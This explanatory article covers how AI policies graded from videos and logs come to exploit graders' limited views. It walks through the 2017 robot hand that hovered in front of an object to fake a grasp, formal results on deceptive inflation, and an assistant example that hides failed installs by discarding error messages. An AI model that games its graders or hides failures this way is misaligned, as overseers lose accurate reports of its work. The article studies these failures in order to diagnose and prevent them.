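# Grading AI from recorded video and logs: what limited viewpoints hide and how policies come to exploit it

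## What does a person see when grading AI from a recording?

Developers of AI systems that control robots or operate computers often rely on people to judge how well the systems perform. A grader watches a short video of an attempt, or reads a log of it, and decides whether it succeeded or which of two attempts went better. Developers use these judgments to compare systems and train them. But the grader is judging a recording, which can make an attempt look successful when the system never did the task.

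In an early case, researchers at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind tried to teach a simulated robot to grasp objects by having people judge video clips of its attempts. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the robot put its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be holding the object. The graders approved of the pose, and training reinforced it.

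### From clicks to behaviour

The robot learned from comparisons between clips, by a method that the team set out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), a technical paper on the same work. The grasping robot does not appear there, but the paper covers a range of other simulated robots and Atari games. The procedure runs as a loop:

1. The robot acts, at first at random.
2. Software picks two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person chooses the better clip, declares a tie, or answers "can't tell". The software leaves "can't tell" answers out of the data.
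3. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices.
4. The robot trains by trial and error to get the highest score it can from the reward model. Its new behaviour supplies new clips.

The third step takes a little mathematics. The reward model gives every moment of a clip a number. Call the totals for the two clips R1 and R2. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is then

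P = e^R1 / (e^R1 + e^R2)

Equal totals give 50%, and totals of 2 and 1 give about 73%. Fitting the model means adjusting its numbers to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

The team also allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that a grader answers at random. Random answers are equally likely to favour either clip, so over many labels they do not change which behaviour is rated higher. The grasping error is not random, because anyone who watches from that camera angle is liable to prefer the same wrong clip. More labels would therefore only reinforce the error in the reward model.

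The method is appealing because it needs so little human time. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 human judgments, which took less than an hour to make, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a scoring formula by hand, which produced backflips that OpenAI describes as a lot less elegant. Each judgment compared two 1.5-second clips, so the graders saw about 45 minutes of footage, or one percent of the robot's experience. The reward model alone scored the rest, applying whatever it had learned from the graders, right or wrong, to behaviour they never saw.

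OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene in the grasping task to make it easier for graders to estimate depth, and reported that this fixed the particular problem. The team did not publish how often the pose misled graders, either before or after the change. The case therefore shows that graders can be misled this way, but gives little evidence of how common it is.

### Between the event and the grader

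A policy is the trained system that chooses actions, such as a robot controller or an agent that uses a computer. A rollout is one complete attempt by a policy at a task. The grader is the person, or the model standing in for a person, who judges a rollout from its recording. A reward model predicts graders' judgments, and developers use its score to train or rank policies. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a policy to score well on a reward learned from human judgments, and companies also use it to tune chatbots. A false success is a rollout that the grader judges successful although the policy did not do the task.

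Robotics papers do not always separate the attempt from its recording. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), for example, defines a rollout as the sequence of observations from the robot's sensors. But with the robot hand, the recording showed a grasp even though the attempt failed.

Everything between the event and the grader that decides what the grader sees makes up the observation channel. Its parts are:

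- Camera position. When one object blocks the camera's line of sight to another, the result is occlusion. A decisive view is one that shows the fact on which success depends, and for the robot hand a view from the side would probably have served.
- Clip boundaries. Atari graders in 2017 sometimes received a clip that began just after the player's character had died. Their instructions told them to treat it as average play.
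- Frame rate and resolution, meaning how many pictures per second the grader gets and how much detail each one holds.
- Playback speed.
- Selection of footage. The 2017 software trained several versions of the reward model and sent people the pairs on which those versions disagreed most. If all the versions had agreed that a hand in front of an object was a grasp, pairs that turned on that question would have had low priority.

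Recordings leave out some facts entirely. The standard versions of the 2017 robot tasks penalise large torques (strong twisting forces at the joints). The researchers removed the penalty because a person watching a video cannot see torque. That was reasonable for an experiment on learning from human judgment alone, but it left the graders no way to discourage a robot from straining its joints. The instructions to graders included a related rule: "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." This rule keeps graders from guessing about what happened before or after the clip, but it doesn't prevent errors like the one with the robot hand, because those graders presumably thought they had witnessed a grasp.

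*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the state of the world, the observation that reaches the human, and the belief the human forms about what happened. In its model, the human's choices follow from that belief. Grading can therefore go wrong because the recording omits the decisive fact, or because the grader draws the wrong conclusion from footage that includes it. The paper mentions the robot hand as a case of misinterpretation, and the white lines fit that reading, since they worked by helping people interpret the scene.

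Giving the reward model better information does not solve the problem. In the 2017 robot tasks, the reward model worked from numerical features of the simulated robot, while the human graders watched video. If the grasping task had been set up the same way, and the features had included the distance between hand and object, the reward model could have distinguished a grasp from a hovering hand. But it would still have been trained to match the graders' choices, and they preferred the hovering hand.

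### Mistake, exploitation and intended deception

A false success can have quite different causes, and it is easy to run them together.

Graders can make honest mistakes even when the robot is untrained. A robot moving at random sometimes passes its hand between the camera and the object, and a grader watching the clip may mistake this for a grasp. Graders can also miss a real grasp that happens out of sight and give it no credit.

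Exploitation begins when training reinforces the grader's mistake. The reward model learns to give high scores when a hand is in front of the object, so the policy gets more reward the more often it takes that pose, and what was a rare accident becomes frequent. Lang and colleagues analyze this incentive formally. It can arise even if the policy has no representation of a camera or a grader.

To deceive intentionally, the policy would have to represent the grader in some way, predict that the grader will form a false belief, and act for that reason. One could look for this by moving the camera without retraining the policy. A policy that aims at the grader's belief, and can tell where the new camera is, should shift its hand to match the new view rather than keep putting it in the old place, as we would expect from a policy that has only learned a rewarded pose. OpenAI reports no such test,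 and nothing in its account suggests that the robot had any model of the people watching it.

Some researchers still call this case "deception" because they define the word without reference to intent. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines it as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" to achieve some outcome other than truth. The paper counts the robot hand as an example, while noting that the behaviour arose "even without the AI being explicitly aware of the human evaluator". Lang and colleagues adopt the same definition because it lets them compare what a human believes about a policy's performance with the truth, without having to establish intent.

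Park and colleagues defend the definition on practical grounds. Philosophers dispute whether AI systems have beliefs and desires, and regulators and engineers cannot wait for them to settle it. Park and colleagues argue that risk management should focus on whether the system shows a pattern of behaviour that people would call deceptive in a human. A chance error does not qualify, because the false beliefs have to be systematically connected to the outcome that training promotes.

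The obvious objection to calling this deception is that a liar, on the traditional account, believes a statement is false and intends the listener to accept it. By an equivalent standard for actions, the robot hand deceived nobody. Park and colleagues accept that critics may resist some of their other examples for this reason, such as chatbots that flatter their users. They reply that all their cases carry connected risks and call for the same kinds of remedy. That reply is not fully convincing for the robot hand. White lines were enough to fix a policy that had found one gap in its graders' view by chance, but they would be a much weaker defence against a system that reasons about its graders and can look for another gap.

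A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), describes deception as inducing false beliefs "to secure self-beneficial outcomes". That wording more strongly suggests that the system has interests of its own, and it is not obvious that a higher reward benefits a robot hand in that sense. "Exploitation" is the safer word for the 2017 case because it implies no more than the evidence supports.

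### How people grade robots now

Comparison by human graders has since become a standard way to rank robot policies. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) uses a network of evaluators at seven academic institutions, all with the same type of robot arm. An evaluator asks a central server for two policies and receives only their network addresses, so they don't know which policies are running. The evaluator arranges a scene, writes an instruction, and runs the policies one after the other from closely matched starting positions. The evaluator then gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, says which was better, and explains why in writing.

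The network made 612 such comparisons. In 11% of them, the evaluator's preference did not match the scores. One evaluator, for instance, judged that both policies had completed the task but preferred the one that succeeded on the first try, a difference that a picture of the final scene would not have shown.

Unlike the graders of 2017, RoboArena's evaluators set out the objects and run the robot themselves, so they can look at the scene from more than the camera's angle. In other schemes, graders see only the recording. *RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 8,500 preferences from online crowdworkers who compared pairs of videos from simulated environments. It also asked them for written reasons, and found that this made their judgments more accurate. Giving reasons may help with inattention, but it can't supply facts that the video leaves out.

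On-site grading has grown too. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,699 blinded comparisons at 124 sites in 41 days, more than nine times RoboArena's total. Up to 30 full-time operators ran the robots and assessed the results. Developers want automatic graders in large part because staffing on that scale is expensive.

Those automatic graders mostly learn from people. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for checking robot behaviour, finds that every kind of human verdict it examines ends up as training data for a checker that takes fewer resources to run. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), for example, trains a reward model on more than a million recorded robot and human attempts, using RoboArena's progress scores as labels where they are available. The model receives only eight frames of each attempt. For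 the RoboArena attempts, it is therefore trained to match the score of an evaluator who was beside the robot, whether or not those frames show what the evaluator saw.

Human graders' blind spots can pass to a reward model in the same way. If graders mistake a hovering hand for a grasp, a reward model that learns to predict their verdicts will score hovering hands as grasps in every training run that uses it. Standard tests may not reveal this error. Tian and colleagues, for example, checked three automatic graders against RoboArena's human scores, which they treated as the truth. On simple pick-and-place tasks, the automatic graders ranked pairs of attempts as the humans had 72 to 77% of the time. On tasks with tools, they agreed with the humans only 52 to 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they tended to reward behaviour that people had marked down. The test could expose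 those errors because the human graders had not made them, but it would have counted any mistake the humans shared as a correct answer.

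## Why does training push a policy toward what the grader cannot see?

Training searches for whatever scores well, and a blind spot in the grader's view gives the policy a cheap way to score well.

Suppose a robot is graded through a single camera on whether it grasps a ball. It can attempt the grasp in plain view, which succeeds 60% of the time, and the grader can see whether it worked. Or it can hover its hand in front of the ball, as the 2017 robot did. Hovering never picks up the ball, but a grader who sees that pose believes with probability 0.8 that it is a grasp. If a real grasp scores 1 and anything else scores 0, the honest attempt averages 0.6, and so does the grader's estimate of it. Hovering always scores 0, but the grader's estimate is 0.8, so a policy trained on the grader's estimates will learn to hover.

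Hovering no longer earns more reward than doing the task once its chance of convincing the grader falls below 0.6 or the robot's success rate rises above 0.8. The risk is therefore greater on hard tasks. A robot that succeeds 10% of the time would gain from a pose that convinces people 20% of the time, but at a 95% success rate, even a pose that convinces people 80% of the time would not help.

Graders who are unsure can make sensible choices and still reward hovering. If a clear grasp scores 1, a hovering hand 0.8 and a visible miss 0, then under the choice formula from the previous section, a grader picks the grasp over the hovering hand 55% of the time and the hovering hand over the miss 69% of the time. The policy hovers even though graders prefer a clear grasp, because it can hover every time but can't always grasp the object.

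### What the reward model learns

Lang and colleagues put this into a general model. A rollout is a sequence of states, s, where a state is everything that is true of the robot and its surroundings at one moment. The return G(s) is how good the rollout really is by the grader's own standards. An observation function O turns the states into a recording, O(s). From the recording the grader forms a belief B, which gives a probability to every sequence s′ that might lie behind it, and values the recording at the average return under that belief:

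G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′), summed over all s′

For the hovering hand this is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

The learning algorithm knows nothing about cameras or beliefs. It assumes that the person saw everything, and it works backwards from the choices. If graders prefer one rollout to another 69% of the time, the gap in value must be log(0.69/0.31), or 0.8. With unlimited comparisons the algorithm recovers every such gap, and with it the value of every rollout up to a constant. But the values it recovers are G_obs, and so the policy π ends up maximising

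J_obs(π) = the average of G_obs over the rollouts that π produces

when people wanted it to maximise J(π), the average of G. The policy in this model sees the full state, but its reward depends only on how each rollout looks.

Most of the model's assumptions are generous, including that the grader has fixed values, that the grader errs only as the choice formula describes, and that comparisons are unlimited. Lang and colleagues expect the problem to be at least as bad in practice. They concede that real people don't hold probabilities over whole sequences of states, and at best form beliefs about a few features of what happened. The analysis also applies to direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the policy on people's comparisons without a separate reward model.

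### Two ways to look better

A policy can raise J_obs by doing better work or by changing the grader's errors, which are of two kinds. A rollout's overestimation error, E⁺, is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it does not. Its underestimation error, E⁻, is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero if it does not. A policy's errors are the averages of these over its rollouts. The hovering policy has an average overestimation error of 0.8, and the honest policy has zero error of both kinds.

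Lang and colleagues then compare the trained policy with the policy that is truly best:

- Deceptive inflation: the trained policy has a higher overestimation error than the best policy, and a higher J_obs.
- Overjustification: the trained policy has a lower underestimation error than the best policy, and a lower J.

In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (Filan, 2024), one of Lang's co-authors explains deceptive inflation and overjustification with a childhood chore. A boy who has to clean the house but wants to play can sweep the dirt under the couch, which is deceptive inflation. Or he can take the long way through the living room so that his parents see him carrying a broom, which is overjustification. His parents then have a more accurate picture of his work, but the cleaning takes longer and he blocks the television.

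Emmons used a phone book to explain why a policy should be compared with the best policy rather than with one that keeps the grader perfectly informed. A robot that stands still leaves you ignorant of the names on page 79, and a robot that read them aloud would fix this, but nobody would call the idle robot deceptive. Measuring errors about the return leaves out facts that nobody cares about, and using the best policy as the baseline compares the robot with one that gets the job done.

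A similar camera example shows how overjustification arises. A robot always succeeds at picking up a ball behind a box, out of the camera's sight. The grader sees only the arm reaching behind the box and estimates a 50% chance that the grasp succeeded, so work worth 1 gets a score of 0.5. The robot could instead carry the ball out and hold it up to the camera. The extra time reduces the value of the work to 0.8, but the grader can see the ball and scores the work accurately. Training therefore selects this behavior, which eliminates the underestimation of 0.5 but lowers true performance from 1 to 0.8.

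This robot will show the ball whenever doing so loses it less reward than the grader's doubt would. If the grader were more than 80% sure that unseen grasps had happened, the robot would stop showing the ball. The same willingness to believe in unseen grasps leads the grader to reward a robot that only hovers its hand in front of the ball.

Overjustification is the milder failure. Filan suggested that a developer who worries about misbehaviour might welcome a robot that makes an effort to show its work. Emmons agreed that it isn't a new danger, and described it as a burden that people accept for being cautious. He also found it hopeful that the training that rewards a policy for misleading people about its failures also rewards it for informing them about its successes.

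### Why at least one of them must happen

The central result of Lang and colleagues, Theorem 4.5, covers deterministic observations, where the same state always produces the same observation. Suppose training produces a policy that maximises J_obs but is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not maximise J_obs. Then, compared with the truly best policy, the trained policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

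The proof is short. For any single rollout at least one of the two errors is zero, so E⁺ − E⁻ always equals G_obs − G. Averaging over a policy's rollouts gives

average E⁺ − average E⁻ = J_obs − J

The trained policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy, so J_obs minus J is larger for the trained policy. That difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so overestimation must be higher, underestimation must be lower, or both. Higher overestimation combined with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and lower underestimation combined with the lower J is overjustification.

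To recover G_obs exactly from graders' choices, the algorithm needs recordings to be deterministic, meaning that the same rollout always produces the same recording. If the camera flickered or software cut a clip at random, the rate at which graders prefer one rollout to another would be an average over many pairs of recordings. The choice formula is nonlinear, so inverting it on that average does not give the average value. Deterministic recordings can still show many different states as the same picture, as they do with the grasp and the hover.

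The theorem does not give the size of the loss, which could be trivial. There is no loss if the policy that looks best is also the best. Overestimation is also an imperfect sign of harm. Lang and colleagues construct one case in which graders overestimate the trained policy even though it is the best available, and another in which the trained policy is better than it looks but still worse than a policy that training did not select. A developer who audited only for overestimation would approve the trained policy in the second case.

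The policy has an incentive to hide even bad events it did not cause. In another constructed example, some episodes start badly by chance. The policy then skips a step that would have earned real reward, because taking it would reveal the bad start.

### Hidden errors and long logs

Lang and colleagues' main examples use logs instead of cameras. An assistant has to install graphics drivers and then, if it seems worthwhile, CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics chips. Installing the drivers adds 1 to the reward, a working CUDA installation adds another 10, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. The assistant can also add `2>/dev/null` to its command to discard error messages. A failure hidden this way subtracts an extra r, because the person dislikes having failures hidden from them.

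The grader reads only the log. If it mentions the drivers but not CUDA, then either the assistant never tried to install CUDA, or it tried, failed and threw away the error. Call the grader's probability for a hidden failure p_hide. A visible failure looks as bad as it is, −5. A hidden one looks like −p_hide × (5 + r), since the grader thinks it quite possible that nothing went wrong. Hiding errors therefore pays whenever

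p_hide < 5/(5 + r)

With r = 1 the threshold is 83%, so a grader who thinks a silent log probably conceals a failure can still reward concealment. Suppose installation succeeds half the time and p_hide is 0.5. The grader correctly values installing openly at 3.5, but values installing with errors suppressed at 4.5 when it is worth only 3.

That threshold does not depend on the chance of success, because the assistant can try honestly and conceal the result only if it fails. In the camera example, more skill removed the incentive to hover only because the robot had to choose between grasping and hovering. If it could instead attempt a grasp and hover after an unseen miss, its average score would be 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92. This strategy would outscore an honest attempt at any skill level short of perfection. More skilled policies would have fewer failures to hide, but training would still reward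 hiding them.

A suspicious grader can also push training toward the wrong behaviour. Suppose installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so the right course is to install the drivers and stop, which is worth 1. A grader with p_hide at 0.9 values the resulting silent log at −4.4. It correctly values an open attempt at −2.5, so training selects the open attempt, which usually fails but shows that the assistant hid nothing. Lang and colleagues show that when the chance of success is below one third but above zero, no level of suspicion leads training to the right behaviour, because a concealed attempt looks exactly like stopping if it fails and far better if it succeeds.

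The other example has an assistant install the programming language Python and then NumPy, a package for numerical work. The normal log shows nothing when NumPy installs correctly. The assistant can switch on verbose logging, which proves the success but gives the reader far more text. Suppose again that installation works half the time and that the long log carries a penalty of 1. A grader who thinks a silent log has a 90% chance of meaning success teaches the assistant to skip NumPy, since skipping it earns most of the credit without the risk of a visible error. At 10%, the grader teaches it to use the verbose log. The better choice changes at 30%. Normal logging, which the person actually wants, is never the best choice at any level of trust, because skipping the installation produces the same silent log and never an error message.

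To check the algebra, Lang and colleagues simulated the grader, trained a reward model on its choices between pairs of rollouts, and computed the best policy for that reward model. They repeated this over a range of penalties and beliefs. In the CUDA example, the policy switched from hiding errors to open logging at exactly the threshold given by the formula. In the NumPy example, the results matched the formula in all but four settings. The experiment confirms that ordinary reward learning recovers G_obs and that the policy follows it, though the simulated assistant had only a handful of states and actions and was not a language model. Because the grader was also simulated, the experiment doesn't show how much real graders trust a silent log.

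### Partway through training

The theorem describes a policy that has maximised J_obs completely. Developers usually hold training back by adding a penalty for straying from the starting policy. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new mix of rollouts has moved from the old one. Training then maximises

average score − β × KL(new policy, old policy)

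where a large β keeps the policy close to where it began.

The best mix under this objective has an exact form. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives it step by step, and the idea is simple. Making one kind of rollout slightly more frequent gains its score, minus β × (log(new frequency/old frequency) + 1). At the best mix this gain must be equal for all kinds of rollout, or else shifting frequency from one to another would help. Setting the gains equal and solving gives

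new frequency ∝ old frequency × e^(score/β)

with a constant that makes the frequencies add up to 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as an update on evidence: the old policy is the prior, and the score supplies the evidence. On that reading a grader's blind spot is false evidence, and the policy updates on it like any other. It makes no difference whether the score comes from people or from an automatic checker.

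Suppose instead that the robot starts out weak. True grasps make up 20% of its rollouts and score 1, false ones make up 5% and score 0.9, and the remaining 75% are visible failures that score 0. At β = 0.5 the weights are e² ≈ 7.39, e^1.8 ≈ 6.05 and 1. Multiplying the shares by these weights and rescaling gives about 58% true grasps, 12% false ones and 30% failures. The share of true grasps has nearly tripled and the share of false ones has more than doubled, both at the expense of visible failures.

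The effect of stronger training depends on small differences in score. The table shows the percentages of true grasps, false grasps and visible failures, in that order, when true grasps score 1.

| | False grasps score 0.9 | False grasps score 1 | False grasps score 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 / 5 / 75 | 20 / 5 / 75 | 20 / 5 / 75 |
| β = 0.5 | 58 / 12 / 30 | 57 / 14 / 29 | 55 / 17 / 28 |
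| β = 0.1 | 92 / 8 / 0 | 80 / 20 / 0 | 60 / 40 / 0 |
| β = 0.05 | 97 / 3 / 0 | 80 / 20 / 0 | 35 / 65 / 0 |

When true and false grasps score equally, training multiplies both by the same factor, so true grasps outnumber false ones four to one however long it runs. If true grasps score slightly higher, false grasps still become more common at first, but true grasps eventually displace them. If false grasps score slightly higher, early training looks much the same as in the other columns, but false grasps later displace true ones and real success falls.

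Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used the same formula to explain why chatbots come to agree more with their users' mistakes. Their result applies to any behaviour that a rollout either shows or doesn't. If p is its starting frequency, then

change in frequency = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀)/Z

where m₁ is the average weight e^(score/β) of rollouts that show the behaviour, m₀ is the average for those that do not, and Z is the average over all of them. For the false grasps at β = 0.5 this is 0.05 × 0.95 × (6.05 − 2.35)/2.53, a rise of seven percentage points. Under gentle training the condition is simpler still: a behaviour spreads if its average score is above the average of all rollouts. The weak robot's average is 0.245. A false grasp does not have to look better than a true one, or even nearly as good. It only has to look better than the robot's usual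 failures.

That comparison assumes that a false success can replace any other rollout. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *CRITICHACK* that this is not always true. For example, a robot that picks one of two cubes by position will stack either the right cube or the wrong one, so stacking the wrong cube becomes more common only if it scores higher than stacking the right one. In their robot experiments, wrong-object failures rose along with successes in the cases the formula identified.

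The factor p × (1 − p) is zero for a behaviour that the starting policy never shows, so its product with any weight is also zero. Luo and colleagues treat the formula as a first approximation when training adjusts the whole network, because such training also creates new behaviour. A robot that has never hovered may therefore still start hovering during training.

The effect also doesn't require training. Suppose the weak robot makes four attempts and only the highest-scoring one is kept. If false grasps score 0.9, the kept attempt is a true grasp 59% of the time, a false one 9% and a visible failure 32%. Shapira and colleagues prove a corresponding condition for this kind of selection.

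### Would a better-informed grader help?

All of this seems to depend on the grader being wrong. An ideal reasoner who knew the policy would know that this robot hovers its hand in front of the ball, and would conclude from the image that it was not holding anything.

Lang and colleagues accept the point and prove that J_obs equals J if the grader knows the policy exactly, knows how the environment works and updates beliefs correctly. Such a grader may misjudge single rollouts, but its beliefs average out to the true frequencies over all the recordings the policy produces. This holds even with the camera switched off, because the grader could work out the policy's average return without watching anything. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, which seems right, because someone who could calculate how well a policy performs would not need to grade recordings of it.

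A policy can learn to exploit even a well-calibrated grader. Suppose that, during grading, the hand has really grasped the ball in 80 of every 100 clips where it blocks the camera's view of the ball. A grader who gives these clips a 0.8 probability of success is perfectly calibrated. The reward model learns to score the pose at 0.8, the policy learns to adopt the pose without grasping the ball, and soon none of the new clips contain a real grasp. Training on estimates that were accurate for the old policy has produced a new policy for which they are wrong. New labels would help if the new clips looked different, but from this camera they look the same as the old ones.

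Filan described this as a problem of equilibrium. If he thinks the robot is probably deceiving him, it will take extra steps to prove that it isn't, but if he thinks deception is very unlikely, it will deceive him. His beliefs have to match the policy they produce. Emmons replied that a grader could choose beliefs strategically, based on the policy that would result. A belief of 0.5 would keep the robot honest in the hovering example, but it leads to the needless display when the grasp is behind the box.

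Sometimes no rule for rating ambiguous footage leads training to favour the best behaviour. Lang and colleagues give an abstract case that can easily be restated with a robot and a camera. The robot can fail openly, hover, or make a real grasp that looks just like hovering except that it occasionally drops the ball in view of the camera. The real grasp is best. If graders rate the ambiguous picture above an open failure, training favours hovering, because hovering never drops the ball. If they rate it below, training favours failing openly, so it never favours the real grasp. An algorithm that knew what the grader could see and believed might sometimes correct for this, but here a successful grasp and hovering look identical, so grading from that camera can't show which is better.

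## What does the viewing angle hide?

A camera turns a three-dimensional scene into a flat picture, which can mislead a grader in three ways. Objects at different distances from the camera can appear to touch, one object can hide another, and anything outside the frame is missing. The 2017 robot hand, which hovered between the camera and the object, may have benefited from both the missing depth and the blocked view.

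### Depth along the line of sight

Some simple geometry shows how little one camera reveals about distance. An object of width D at distance Z produces an image

w = f × D / Z

pixels wide, where f is the focal length, a measure of how strongly the lens magnifies, expressed here in pixels. Suppose f is 1,000 and a robot closes its fingers 2 m from the camera. A ball 5 cm wide would appear 25 pixels wide if it were between the fingers. If it is 3 cm behind them, directly along the camera's line of sight, it appears 24.6 pixels wide. The robot has missed the ball, but the ball's image has shrunk by less than half a pixel.

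A second camera, also 2 m away but at 90 degrees to the first, shows the same gap as 1,000 × 0.03 / 2 = 15 pixels, more than half the width of the ball. If the second camera is instead at an angle θ to the first, it shows the gap as 15 × sin θ pixels.

| Angle between the cameras | Size of the 3 cm gap in the second picture |
|---|---|
| 10° | 2.6 pixels |
| 30° | 7.5 pixels |
| 45° | 10.6 pixels |
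| 90° | 15 pixels |

A second camera near the first therefore adds little. Moving the first camera closer is a poor substitute for a side view. At 1 m, the ball's image would still shrink by only 1.5 pixels, while a side camera at that distance would show a 30-pixel gap. Every camera position also shows gaps poorly in one direction. A camera directly overhead would show this gap clearly, but it would be bad at showing whether the fingers were level with the ball or 3 cm above it.

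Graders have other cues to depth, such as shadows or whether the ball moves when the hand lifts, but people judge depth poorly even with good cues. The psychologists Todd and Norman asked observers to judge the shapes of real and virtual objects from combinations of texture, motion and the difference between the two eyes' images. The observers made large, consistent errors and differed widely from one another.

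A side view also helps only if the grader uses it. *World Action Agent* (2026) describes a robot controlled by a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text. Before closing the gripper on a pudding box, the model judged that both fingers overlapped the sides of the box, although it had a side view that showed the box out of line with the fingers. The gripper closed on nothing. The model detected the empty grasp in the next image, but similar attempts used up the rest of the episode. This is one of three failures selected from 200 episodes, so it doesn't show how often the error occurs.

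### Occlusion and the edge of the frame

A camera has to move farther to see around an obstacle that is close to the object. Suppose a flat hand 10 cm wide is directly between the camera and the 5 cm ball. If the hand is 20 cm in front of the ball, the camera has to swing about 20 degrees around the ball to see all of it. If the hand is 3 cm in front, the camera has to swing about 60 degrees. A hand hovering very close to the ball looks most like a grasp, and moving the camera slightly is least likely to expose it.

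Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering the View*, measure occlusion in a simulator by rendering the scene twice:

visibility = target pixels visible with the obstacle / target pixels visible without it

The ratio is used to study robots that move their own cameras, but it applies to any camera. It doesn't show which part of an object is hidden, so a grader may see 90% of a ball and still not see whether the fingers touch it.

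A camera also misses whatever lies outside its frame. At a distance of 2 m, the 1,280-pixel-wide picture from the earlier example covers 2.56 m of the scene. The same camera on the robot's wrist, 15 cm from the object, covers only 19 cm. It shows the fingers in detail, but it can easily miss the shelf or plate where the object should go.

Even so, single-camera grading is common. *FailBench* (2026), which tests how well vision-language models judge robot success, draws on several existing collections of robot recordings. For one of them, each sample is a start frame and an end frame from one external camera.

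### A benchmark that labels what each camera shows

In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how a missing camera view affects automatic graders. Their benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, contains 1,117 videos of five types of real robots attempting 52 tasks. Up to three cameras recorded each attempt. The robots ran trained policies, so the failures arose naturally. All 27 graders were AI models, so the study does not show how well people would have judged the same videos.

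Annotators went through each attempt frame by frame, using whichever views showed the decisive facts, and marked when the robot completed, failed or undid a part of the task. Separately, they labelled 715 single-view videos as giving sufficient evidence to judge the task, 374 as giving partial evidence and 28 as giving insufficient evidence, so more than a third of the single views were inadequate. This share is not an estimate for robot video in general, because the annotators had selected the attempts.

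The benchmark has four groups of test cases, which Liang and colleagues call contrast suites:

- Action–Effect: the robot makes the right movement without the right result, such as wiping a table with an empty gripper.
- Semantic/Ordered Constraint: the robot handles an object competently, but it is the wrong object, the wrong destination or the wrong order.
- Persistence/Reversal: the robot achieves something and later loses it.
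- Visibility: the camera gives reduced evidence, and in most cases another camera gives a sufficient view of the same attempt.

The graders are 19 specialised reward models, seven general-purpose models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and one model that chooses among fixed answers. The main test measures whether a grader's score rises when the robot gets closer to finishing the task and falls when it gets further away. Sampling once a second gave 17,381 steps on which the true state changed, and the robot got further from finishing on only 1,702 of them.

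Rises are so common that a grader that always predicted progress would have high accuracy, so the study uses Macro-F1, the average of the F1 for rises and the F1 for falls. For rises, F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of predicted rises that were real and recall R is the share of real rises that the grader caught. Always answering "rising" gives a precision of 0.902 and a recall of 1, so the F1 for rises is 0.949. The F1 for falls is zero, which makes the Macro-F1 0.474. Half of the 18 specialised graders that worked from a single view scored below that. The best single-view result was 0.632, by GPT-6.1 Sol when it compared two images at a time.

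Graders did better at judging whole attempts. In tasks where some attempts got further than others, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final score to the most complete attempt 85% of the time, compared with 44% for a random choice. But some graders were much easier to fool with a failed attempt than others. Liang and colleagues measured what share of 34 failed attempts from the Action–Effect and Constraint suites scored at least as high as a typical completed one. It was 3% for a grader called Flora-Rewarder, 6% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 72% for VLAC-8B. In one example, a robot made the motion of watering a plant without watering it, and six of the nine graders shown kept or raised their scores.

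The Persistence/Reversal suite tests whether a grader lowers its score when a robot undoes its own progress. In one attempt, a robot returns books to a shelf and then knocks the shelf over. Five of nine graders dropped their scores almost to zero, but two ended higher than before the shelf fell. Across the benchmark, Robometer caught 55% of the drops in progress that followed the loss of something already achieved, and the newer 8B version of Robo-Dopamine caught 68%. VLAC-Cut, the specialised single-view grader that was best at detecting drops overall, caught 15%. These figures come from 66 one-second steps in only seven attempts, so the ranking could easily change with more data. They do show that a good camera position is not enough, because a grader can have the shelf in full view and still credit the robot for books that are no longer on it.

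### When the decisive view is missing

Liang and colleagues isolated the effect of the camera by pairing each of 347 videos with reduced evidence with a sufficient view of the same attempt. The robot's behaviour and the correct answers were identical within each pair. Macro-F1 was lower on the reduced view for 24 of 26 graders, and at least 0.04 lower for 15 of them.

| Grader | Sufficient view | Reduced view |
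|---|---|---|
| RynnValue-8B | 0.570 | 0.441 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.466 | 0.337 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.559 | 0.491 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.618 | 0.557 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.582 | 0.527 |
| VLAC-Cut-30B | 0.588 | 0.561 |
| SOLE-R1-8B | 0.494 | 0.498 |

All but six of the reduced views still gave partial evidence, so the table mostly shows what happens when a camera hides only some of the evidence. The general-purpose models in the table scored every image of a video in order.

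A separate test used 22 views that showed nothing of the task. When general-purpose models compared images two at a time, six of the seven reported progress on 55 to 99% of the steps. When they scored the whole sequence, their scores stayed nearly constant. A flat score is a more sensible response to seeing nothing, but a robot that is standing still would also get one.

No grader in the study could report that the evidence was insufficient, whereas the people who graded the 2017 robots could answer "can't tell". For the general-purpose models, this restriction was partly the experimenters' choice, because their instructions for comparing two images required an answer of +1 or −1 even when the evidence was ambiguous. The study therefore doesn't show whether a model like GPT-6.1 Sol could recognise a useless view if it were allowed to abstain.

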